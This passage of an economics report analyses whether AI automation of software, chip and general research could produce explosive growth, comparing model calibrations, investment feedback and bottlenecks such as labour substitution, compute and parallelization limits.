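Outside AI and chips, the evidence on research comes mostly from individual tools. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 30% reduction in certain errors in reading DNA and, at the software company Schrödinger, a roughly fourfold speedup in models of the forces between atoms, which chemists use to screen possible drugs and materials. Managers at the companies involved vouch for the benefits, but they are customers or partners of Google. Results in mathematics are easier to verify because anyone can check a proof or a construction. In 2025, AlphaEvolve worked on more than 50 open problems, matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in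 20%.

It's hard to infer a rate of discovery from such results. A chemist who can screen four times as many molecules doesn't produce four times as many medicines, because someone still has to make the promising molecules and test them on patients. The mathematical problems also suited the method, so a 20% success rate on them is weak evidence of how well it would work in mathematics generally.

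*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

These are opinions rather than measurements. Executives are unlikely to notice a gain of a fraction of a percent, and may credit AI with gains that came from elsewhere. But their opinions suggest that the link from AI to output is very weak so far. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow 36-fold in three years. A 0.8% rise in output over that period would then be about 0.002% for each 1% increase in computing, before counting any improvement in software (another rough, original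 calculation). In the simple model of automation, where this response equals AI's share of the tasks in producing goods, that share would be about one five-hundredth. As noted earlier, though, growth in such models can remain ordinary until automation gets close to the threshold.

In programming, where people use AI most heavily, it has increased activity more than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A company that counts lines of code could therefore overestimate how much AI has benefited its customers.

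### Who pays for the chips

An AI company can spend its own revenue on computing, so the investment loop can operate before national income rises. Cunningham and colleagues consider effects of this kind "self-evidently already occurring", and revenue has grown fast enough to make that plausible. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion at the end of July,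 according to a single source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is between 14% and 19% of that, depending on which figure for OpenAI is right. The comparison is crude. Some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI, and the four companies also sell AI services. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for salaries and electricity, so they can't spend all their revenue on new computers.

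Most of the money must therefore come from profits on advertising, shopping and older cloud services, from loans, and from sales of shares. Those who provide it expect AI to earn it back. The spending buys chips that are used for AI research, but it depends on a forecast of future output, and the feedback loop is complete only if that output arrives.

Suppose a better model raises AI revenue by 10%, and AI revenue pays for 15% of new computing. Spending on computing then rises by 1.5% through this feedback. If spending rises by 30% that year, the other 28.5 percentage points are due to changed expectations or money from other businesses. An economist who divided 30 by 10 would be attributing the whole rise to AI revenue, and would estimate the feedback to be 20 times as strong as it is.

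A few years of rapid construction can occur even if the feedback loop is weak. The growth models assume that people put a constant share of output into computers, but optimistic investors can raise that share. The stock of computers then grows faster than output for as long as the share keeps rising. The share can't rise forever, and when it levels off, growth in computing slows to the rate that growth in output can support. If investors lose confidence, it slows further.

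The balance may be shifting, because OpenAI's revenue has been growing faster than the four companies' capital spending. This doesn't show the size of the link, since revenue also rises when a company hires salespeople or when more customers try an existing product. To estimate the link, a company would have to compare its revenue before and after a new model, adjust for those other causes, and trace how much of the remaining difference it spent on computing.

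### The links compared

The delays for training, chip-making and factories follow Forethought's estimates. The others are rough judgements.

| Link | Strongest evidence | Size, if known | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to software performance | Long records in five fields, by Thompson and colleagues | About 240 Elo points in chess for ten times the computing; the share due to computing alone is uncertain | None for existing programs, about three months to train a new AI system |
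| Chips to software efficiency | Small experiments, extrapolated by Gundlach and colleagues | 0.35% per 1% more computing against an LSTM, zero against an ordinary transformer | About three months for a training run |
| AI software to AI software | Use at Google, self-reported by Google DeepMind | 1% off one training run | Days to months |
| AI software to chips | Circuit design for Google's TPUs, self-reported by Google DeepMind | Unknown | Months of design, then many months to make the chips; years if factories need new equipment |
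| AI to other research | Individual tools, reported by Google DeepMind and its customers | About fourfold for one kind of simulation; effect on discoveries unknown | Days for a calculation, years where it needs physical tests |
| AI to firms' output | Executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues | Over 80% of firms report no productivity effect in three years; 0.8% more output expected in the next three | Probably several years |
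| AI revenue to computing | Press reports of revenue and capital spending | Revenue of two leading AI companies equals 14–19% of four large companies' planned capital spending; the response to better AI is unknown | Months to rent or buy computers, years to build chip factories |

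## Model calibrations of how far spillovers lower the threshold

Nobody has measured every link of the loop together, so estimates of the overall threshold come from models that combine separate findings. The simplest calibration puts the estimated returns to research into the explosion condition. With the values used earlier (returns of 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and a labour share of 0.6), the condition of Davidson and colleagues becomes

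fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

where the four shares are the fractions of tasks that AI performs in software research, chip research, general research, and the production of goods and services.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software and chip research equally | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
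| Software research, with 5% in each other sector | 67% |

The last row shows how much a little automation in other sectors lowers the threshold for software. Automating 5% of the work in each of them adds 0.05 × 6.53, or 0.33, so software has to contribute only the remaining 0.67. If AI did all the software research, growth would explode for any rS above 0.67. Economists disagree about whether rS is above or below 1, but here a value of 0.8 would be enough. Most of the reduction comes from automating chip research. If AI did 5% of the work in general research and goods production but none in chip research, rS would have to exceed 0.92.

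If AI did the same share of the work in every sector but each sector's loop stayed separate, growth would explode only at 20% automation, when the strongest loop, chips, could sustain it alone. Joining the loops lowers the threshold to 13%. This reduction of about a third comes from AI-mediated spillovers and investment feedback. The baseline has no direct knowledge spillovers, although the historical returns already include some of their effect.

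### How the threshold changes with the returns

The table below is an original calculation from the same formula. Each row changes only the values named in it. "None" means even full automation of software research would not be enough.

| Returns to research | Software only | Chips only | Software and chips | All sectors | Software, with 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 20% | 17% | 13% | 67% |
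| rH = 3 | 100% | 33% | 25% | 18% | 77% |
| rH = 2 | 100% | 50% | 33% | 22% | 82% |
| rH = 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 28% | 87% |
| rS = 0.5 | None | 20% | 18% | 14% | None |
| rS = 2 | 50% | 20% | 14% | 12% | 34% |
| rA = 0.16 | 100% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| All three halved | None | 40% | 33% | 23% | None |

The uniform threshold depends mostly on the return to chip research, rH. Halving the return to software research barely changes the threshold, though it makes a software-led explosion much harder. A lower rH is plausible, because measuring progress by computation per dollar instead of transistor count could reduce it to about 3, as could correcting for past help from software. The 13% figure is therefore less precise than it looks.

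A lower rH raises the threshold but makes the connections between sectors more important. At rH = 1, any sector alone would need full automation to cross the threshold, whereas all of them together would need only 28% automation. When one loop is very strong, as in the baseline, the others add less.

In their column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the impact of automating one in final goods production, but their formula gives a ratio of 5 to 1. The ratio of chip research to general research is 5 to 0.53, or about nine, so the column may have compared chips with the wrong sector.

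As in the earlier example, growth rises steeply as automation nears the threshold. According to the column, steady output growth doubles when AI performs 8% of tasks. With all research staffs growing as fast as the population, the simplified formula puts the doubling at about 7%. It gives steady growth of 3.6 times the original rate at 10% automation and 9 times at 12%. A small error in the estimated threshold would therefore greatly change the predicted growth rate.

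### A test of the loop inside AI research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from scores on many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models, differ by one point on the index.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, the rise in research effort from one more point of capability, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. They set the returns to research at 1, their estimate from recent growth rates. From data on past models, they estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective computing power, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition therefore holds if each point of capability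 raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They have almost no direct evidence for that last number, so they make a rough comparison. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

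In the original calculations that follow, that 9% corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56. A one-off discovery that initially adds one point would eventually add 2.3 points after all later rounds of feedback. So a loop can more than double the effect of each improvement without producing lasting acceleration.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction:

- The fourfold gain is for people, and research also needs computers. If people account for a third of research effort, total effort rises only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point.
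- Staff may overestimate their gains. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be 2–4% a point even if all of it counted as research effort.
- The average hides recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the current rate would be right at the threshold.
- The threshold depends on the returns to research. With an r of 2.1, which the highest estimate of efficiency gains implies, it would fall to about 7%.

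The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead is for Opus 4.8, a different model. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The calibration covers only the feedback loop in which more capable AI improves algorithms and better algorithms make AI more capable. It leaves out the loops in which extra revenue or output pays for more computers and data, partly because those loops are slower. It also has no separate field of chip research. Feedback across the whole economy could therefore be stronger than in this calibration.

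Davidson and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much the missing loops might matter. If software supplied 0.56, the other sectors would have to supply the remaining 0.44, which would require about 7% automation in each, or about 12% with rH = 2. This calculation treats a gain in capability as equivalent to a gain in AI labour, which it may not be.

### GATE and the price of research

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, calculates the level of automation instead of assuming it. A hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computers, and research on software and hardware to get the most value from consumption over time. More computing and better algorithms allow larger training runs, which let AI perform more tasks. For example, if full automation takes 100,000 times as much training as the first significant automation, each tenfold increase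 in training automates another fifth of the tasks that people did at the start.

Several features of the model slow growth. Expanding the stock of computers quickly costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Software and hardware can also improve only up to a ceiling. The speed of research falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, measured in logarithms, so halfway there research advances at half the speed it otherwise would. Because of these ceilings, growth can't stay hyperbolic forever. *GATE* therefore has no explosion threshold in the sense used here, and instead examines how high the growth rate gets.

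Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year takes 50–70% automation. They then added three obstacles at once:

- AI developers get only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
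- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to other tasks.

Growth was then 12% a year at 40% automation, and still passed 30% around the point of full automation.

These percentages are higher than 13% but refer to a different outcome. An economy just past an explosion threshold could grow by 3% a year, and one growing by 20% a year could still never meet the condition for lasting acceleration. In *GATE*, the tasks that people still do can also limit total output, unlike in Davidson and colleagues' baseline.

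The models also treat research differently. *GATE* measures research effort by spending alone, not by the number of human or AI researchers. A calculation made for this report illustrates the effect. It leaves out the ceilings, the adjustment costs and the limits from human tasks, and assumes returns of 1 for software and 5 for chips. If output rises by 1% and all spending keeps pace, the economy buys 1% more computers and eventually gets 1% better software and 5% better chips, so AI labour rises by 7%. Growth therefore explodes if a 1% rise in AI labour raises output by more than a seventh of a percent, which happens once AI performs about 14% of the tasks in goods production.

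In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automating only goods production would require AI to do all of it. In the stripped-down version of *GATE*, AI would have to do only 14%, because more spending always produces more research, even if AI does none of that research. In reality, a country that doubles its research budget can't immediately hire twice as many good chip engineers, and some of the money goes into higher salaries. The documentation for *GATE* suggests lowering λ to include this limit. Both calculations use the same returns for chips, and each adds a different route by which those returns feed back, so the similarity between 14% and 13% doesn't independently confirm either figure.

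*GATE* has weaker feedback loops in other respects, because it has no general research that raises productivity outside AI, and better software doesn't directly supply more AI researchers. In the model, software can improve extremely fast only if the economy also grows extremely fast, which Potlogea and Ho estimate to mean more than 1,000% a year. The model therefore can't represent AI software improving rapidly inside a few companies while most of the economy changes little.

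The investment predictions are a reason for caution. In the default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output. Adding the first two obstacles reduced it only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho think actual investment may be too low, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The planner in the model has a strong reason to spend early, because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. A company has much less reason to do so if it expects competitors, taxes or regulators to take most of that value.

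### Probabilities instead of a single threshold

Forethought judges how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration once AI does all the work, rather than calibrating a full economic model. It puts the probability at 50% for software, 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production alone and 90% for all three loops together.

Estimated returns for software include 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. After allowing for limits on the computing power available for experiments, Forethought cites 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range.

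The estimate for chips starts with a return of 5, the same as Davidson and colleagues use. Assuming that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research lowers the return to 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which might double the return to 6. Using up the easier ideas could bring it down to 4, and physical limits could lower it further.

Two calibrations can use the same historical estimate and reach different conclusions because they adjust it differently. The 60% adjustment alone raises the uniform threshold in the Davidson formula from 13% to 18%. The doubling for capability would lower the threshold, but the formula leaves it out because better chips in that formula supply only more AI labour of the same quality.

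Forethought's central estimate for the chip technology loop is about 4, but it still gives a 35% chance that this loop is too weak on its own. If that means rH is below 1, the uniform threshold would be above 28%, with the other returns unchanged. A single best estimate of each return doesn't show this uncertainty. In the baseline formula, full automation of every sector gives a total of 7.5, far above the threshold of 1, so the remaining 10% doubt in Forethought's estimate for all three loops must come from the possibility that the returns are much lower than the central estimates or that the simple model is wrong.

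### Why a threshold does not give a date

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long their model economy would take to reach a singularity, the date at which growth becomes infinite in the equations. The totals in the table below are original calculations from the condition, using its baseline returns.

| Automation | Total (the threshold is 1) | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
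| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 6 |

These are conditional results, not forecasts. The simulations raise automation to its new level in a single step and then hold it there. Companies would take years to reach that level, and the simulated years don't include that time. On the other hand, automation probably wouldn't stop at 15% or 20%, and any further increase would speed up growth. The simulations also use investment rates of 41% and 25%, which the paper calls unrealistic. Lower rates would delay the singularity because computers would accumulate more slowly at first, but they wouldn't change the explosion condition. An appendix presents a slower variant.

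The software scenario arrives first even though its total is lower than that of 20% automation everywhere, probably because the condition includes the eventual effect of research, however long it takes. At the speeds worked out earlier, half the gain from extra research effort takes about a decade to arrive in chips but only months in software. Chips therefore matter a lot for whether the threshold is crossed, but much less in the first few years afterwards.

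The time to the singularity also depends on the starting growth rates. If the population is constant and machines don't wear out, halving the starting growth rate of every technology and capital stock doubles that time but doesn't change the threshold. The next table, another original calculation, starts from output growth of 3% a year and uses the baseline returns and λ = 1. The sectors' starting growth rates are in the proportions they would keep as growth accelerates.

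| Automation in every sector | Years until output growth reaches 6% | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 520 | 1,030 |
| 15% | 220 | 440 |
| 20% | 63 | 125 |
| 30% | 30 | 60 |

In this calculation, the singularity is 125 years away at 20% automation, compared with nine years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from how fast AI labour grows at the start. Here it initially grows by about 13% a year, whereas the published simulations follow trends in AI progress, with the stock of chips and training efficiency each growing at least threefold a year.

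Neither starting point is clearly right. AI is already growing much faster than the rest of the economy, so the longer times are probably overestimates. But companies achieved this growth partly by hiring more researchers and spending a rising share of income on chips, and they cannot do either forever. If growth in AI slowed before automation was extensive enough to make up for the slowdown, the economy could cross the threshold with little of that growth left, and the longer times would be more accurate.

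## Bottlenecks that weaken or break the loops

The explosion thresholds given so far come from a formula in which AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. If AI does half the tasks, 10% more AI labour raises total labour by about 5%, whether there are ten AI workers for every person or ten million. In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour, θ, equals 1.

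If θ is below 1, the scarcer kind of labour limits the result. Once a drug company has far more promising molecules than its doctors can test on patients, more AI chemists add almost nothing. The explosion condition then also requires AI to keep taking over the tasks that hold everything else back.

### How the response to AI fades

The formula for effective labour, L, is simplest when θ is 0.5. Let N be the number of people, X the amount of AI labour and f the share of tasks that AI performs. If people and AI systems each spread themselves evenly over their own tasks,

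1/L = (1−f)²/N + f²/X

The percentage response of L to a 1% rise in AI labour is the second term's share of the right-hand side. With half the tasks automated and as much AI labour as human labour, the two terms are equal, so the response is 0.5. If AI labour per worker then rises tenfold, the second term shrinks to a tenth of the first, and the response falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Total labour rises only 1.8-fold, compared with 3.2-fold at θ = 1, and even infinite AI labour would only double it from its starting level.

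This response replaces the automation share in the explosion condition. With the baseline returns to research and half the tasks automated in every sector, the total starts at 3.8, above the threshold of 1. It falls to 1 once AI labour per worker has grown 6.5-fold and to 0.7 after a tenfold increase, so growth accelerates at first and then slows.

Stronger links between sectors only postpone this. If the returns to chip research were 50 instead of 5, the total would stay above 1 until AI labour per worker had grown about 50-fold. Because AI-mediated spillovers and investment feedback both work through a response that shrinks towards zero, neither can produce an explosion while automation stays fixed and partial. (Direct knowledge spillovers could, but they seem too weak to do so without AI.)

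### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues reply that automation needn't stay fixed. If AI takes over new tasks fast enough, the response to AI labour stays constant and the threshold still applies. At θ = 0.5, this requires the ratio of automated to human tasks to rise with the square root of AI labour per worker. The table is this report's own calculation from the formula above.

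| AI labour per worker | Response if automation stays at 50% | Automation that keeps the response at 0.5 | Automation that keeps the economy at the baseline threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 76% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 97% | 93% |

How fast automation must advance depends on how quickly AI labour grows. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, AI labour grows about tenfold a year, so each row of the table comes roughly a year after the one above. Keeping the response at 0.5 would then require going from half the tasks to three quarters in a single year. If AI labour grew by 10% a year, the same step could be spread over 24 years. A lower θ also requires more automation. At θ = 0.3, tenfold growth in AI labour requires 83% automation instead of 76%.

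In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, greater efficiency supplies more AI researchers, while greater capability reduces the share of research that only people can do. That share sets a ceiling on what any number of AI researchers can achieve. If each 1% gain in capability removes μ% of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling rises by μ/(1−θ)%. Capability can keep accelerating only if λμ/(1−θ) is greater than β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, μ has to be above 0.67. If μ is lower, human tasks take up a growing share of the effective cost of research until they determine its pace, however quickly the automated part improves.

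The reply has a limit, because the required automation approaches 100%. If some tasks can never be automated, the condition eventually fails, though this may happen very late. If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, total labour can rise to 400 times what people could supply alone at θ = 0.5, or 72 times at θ = 0.3. With the baseline returns and θ = 0.5, the total would stay above 1 until there were about 2,400 units of AI labour per worker. An economy with permanent bottlenecks can't grow hyperbolically forever, but its growth could still accelerate enormously before the bottlenecks stopped the acceleration.

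### What seventy years of automation suggest

Past automation offers some evidence about how strongly the tasks people still do hold back growth. In a preliminary draft titled *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide American productivity growth since 1950 into contributions from better machines, better workers and everything else.

Jones and Tonetti had official data on output, labour and capital, but none on which tasks machines performed. So they used ChatGPT's research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate what fraction of each was automated in different years. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assume that newly automated tasks had taken at least as much labour as the average human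 task.

With θ set at 0.3, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. People barely improved. In the paper's example, a graduate without a computer probably inverts matrices about as well today as in 1950. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had still improved at the same rate, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The share of income paid to capital would have fallen to nearly zero instead of reaching 42%.

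This supports both sides of the argument about θ. Better machines would have done little without the spread of automation, as expected if θ is below 1. But automation spread quickly enough to keep capital's share of income, which measures how strongly output responds to capital, between 33% and 42% in the four years the paper uses for its calibration. Davidson and colleagues' reply depends on this kind of balance. However, machines were improving by a few percent a year, whereas AI labour may be growing tenfold.

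Other evidence also suggests that θ is below 1. Most published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they should overstate θ because they include the effect of automating more tasks. The share of business income paid for information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If θ were above 1, so much cheap computing should have raised that share. These statistics mostly predate the recent boom in AI data centres.

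The 87% figure is much less secure. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that ChatGPT had overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. At θ = 0.5, the lost growth is 134% of the actual growth, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The headline estimate of the lead also fell between drafts, from 5 points or more in every sector in January 2026, using a slightly different measure, to 3 or more in March.

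### Simulated growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. More output pays for more research, research improves machines, and companies switch a task to machines when that becomes cheaper. In one simulation, machines improve at their historical rate across private business, while in the other, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Business as a whole | Computer industry |
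|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Explodes, but only after more than 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people always have to do 3% of tasks | Eventually falls towards 0.5% | Eventually falls towards 0.5% |

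In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether a few tasks will always need people makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, because the economy still has many other tasks to automate. If automation continues at its past pace, which jobs machines can never do may therefore matter little for growth this century. In the second simulation, tasks that always need people make a difference within decades.

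The explosion condition is a poor guide to these paths. Jones and Tonetti calculate an index of increasing returns that, like the total in the Davidson formula, must exceed 1 for growth to explode. The index is 0.95 for business as a whole, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth has risen by only half a percentage point by 2075. For computers the index is 2.06, but the explosion still takes 40 years.

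Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects automation to come sooner than he does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is mostly about what share of the remaining human tasks machines will take over each year. In the computer simulation, this share is initially about 4%. In the tenfold example above, this share has to be half in the first year to keep the response constant. If a single AI system can learn thousands of office tasks at once, 4% is much too low. But the history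 of one industry can't show whether that will happen, and the computer industry's record includes decades in which people still did much of the work.

A simpler calculation in the paper shows how much the gains from automation depend on θ. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at θ = 0.3, by 50% at 0.5, and 3.4-fold at 0.75. These figures hold the output of all other tasks constant. If displaced workers doubled the labour in the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, the 18% would become about 48% (an original calculation), which is still small given infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

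### Can researchers replace computing?

Computing power can be a bottleneck too. AI research uses it alongside researchers, so whether a software explosion can happen with a fixed stock of computers depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing can replace researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. Companies should have responded by using much more computing per researcher if the two can easily replace each other, but hardly any more if each researcher needs a fixed amount.

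With research computing as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so doubling the relative cost of researchers leads to six times as much computing per researcher. But experiments on large models need more computing than experiments on small ones. The second version therefore uses as its input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives an estimate of −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

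The two results imply opposite answers about whether software progress can accelerate with fixed computing. Under the first, it can if λ is greater than β. Under the second, it can do so only if β is negative, but then a constant team of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress.

Neither result is strong. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. The largest problem is that companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went to experiments, which implies nine times as much as went to final training runs. A wrong ratio would distort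 the results if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the error was the same size every year. In the second version, the assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so the data contain no independent evidence about how that number responds to prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The choice between the two versions also matters for spillovers. If computing is simply scarce, better chips relieve the shortage. But if progress depends on the number of near-full-size experiments, better chips help only if companies don't enlarge their biggest models in the same proportion. If a laboratory has ten times the computing but its models take ten times as much computing to train, it can run only as many large experiments as before. Learning to predict the results of large experiments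 from small ones would then help more than a new generation of chips.

### Limits to working in parallel

Even with enough computers, a research project may be unable to use a million AI researchers at once. The standard equation allows for duplicated effort through λ, but as long as λ is positive, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

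Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at any moment. The ceiling rises with "parallelization technology", which includes software for coordinating teams of AI agents and simulators that let engineers test many changes at once. Whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use it in parallel, limits progress. There are three possibilities:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual explosion condition is unchanged.
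- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Returns to research above 1 are therefore still necessary for a software explosion in this model, but no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data can't settle whether an explosion would happen. He says the relevant parameter has barely been studied.

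Trammell sees two main causes of the ceiling in AI research. The first is that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments but doesn't finish any one of them sooner, as faster chips would. The second is that AI researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. AI systems have some advantages over people here, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Replacing people with AI could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr.

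This limit applies only to the number of researchers. AI systems could also become more intelligent or more varied. Trammell expects automation to speed up innovation greatly in many fields, even if the limit rules out an explosion. He proposes measuring the limit by giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

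### Which bottlenecks the sectors share

Spillovers help most when another sector can relieve a bottleneck. Better chips ease a shortage of computing power for software research. Higher revenue pays for training data, and AI systems might design the practice tasks that later systems learn from, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A calculation that treats software in isolation therefore makes such bottlenecks look more permanent than they are.

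Other bottlenecks, such as a limit on electricity, affect several sectors together. If the electricity supply were fixed, companies could no longer run more computers by spending more money, so goods production and general research would drop out of the explosion condition. Better software would still count, and so would better chips to the extent that they did more computation with the same energy. If energy efficiency had the same returns to research as transistor counts, which is uncertain, the baseline threshold would rise from 13% to 17% of tasks. If chips also stopped becoming more efficient, software would have to satisfy the condition alone.

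Money could also run short. The four largest technology companies plan $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and their capital spending is growing by 77% a year. At that rate it would exceed the world's present output of about $100 trillion within nine years. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility running out of GDP. AI can postpone it only by raising output, and AI's effect on output is the weakest link measured so far.

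Physical experiments and factories cause delays more than permanent limits. Delays slow the acceleration of growth, whereas a fixed limit on an input that nothing can replace can break the explosion condition itself. Suppose the loops together turn each 1% gain in AI labour into another 1.3% after a year. By the formula Burtsev uses, the gain can then grow by at most about 26% a year. If building permits and factory construction stretch the delay to three years, each 1% gain still leads to another 1.3%, so the condition still holds, but the maximum falls to about 9% a year.

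Regulation and public opposition can weaken the loops or break them. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of cancelled projects over three years. That is modest next to $725 billion of planned spending in one year, and some companies can presumably build elsewhere. Restrictions on selling AI systems could do more damage, because slower sales would leave less revenue to buy the next round of computers. A rule that applied to both AI research and data centres would hold up software, hardware and investment at once, and technical progress in one could not make up for delays in the others.

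The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* raises a broader objection, that the world doesn't have enough resources to produce 30 times as much output with current methods. At 30% growth a year, output would reach that level in 13 years. That shortage rules out growth that only scales up current production, but growth has always partly come from new methods that use different resources. Developing them would take research and physical testing, so the objection is better evidence for delays than for a permanent ceiling.

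### The case on each side

One essential task that resists automation is enough for bottlenecks to prevail, so the opposing case has to show that AI will take over almost every task, and quickly enough to match the growth of AI labour. Experience so far favours the bottleneck view. Computing power has grown more than almost anything else in economic history, yet economic growth has stayed near 2% because people, buildings and organizations didn't improve at the same rate. The last tasks to be automated may also be the hardest, since companies first automate what machines do well. Some limits may also affect every field of research at once. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond existing human concepts.

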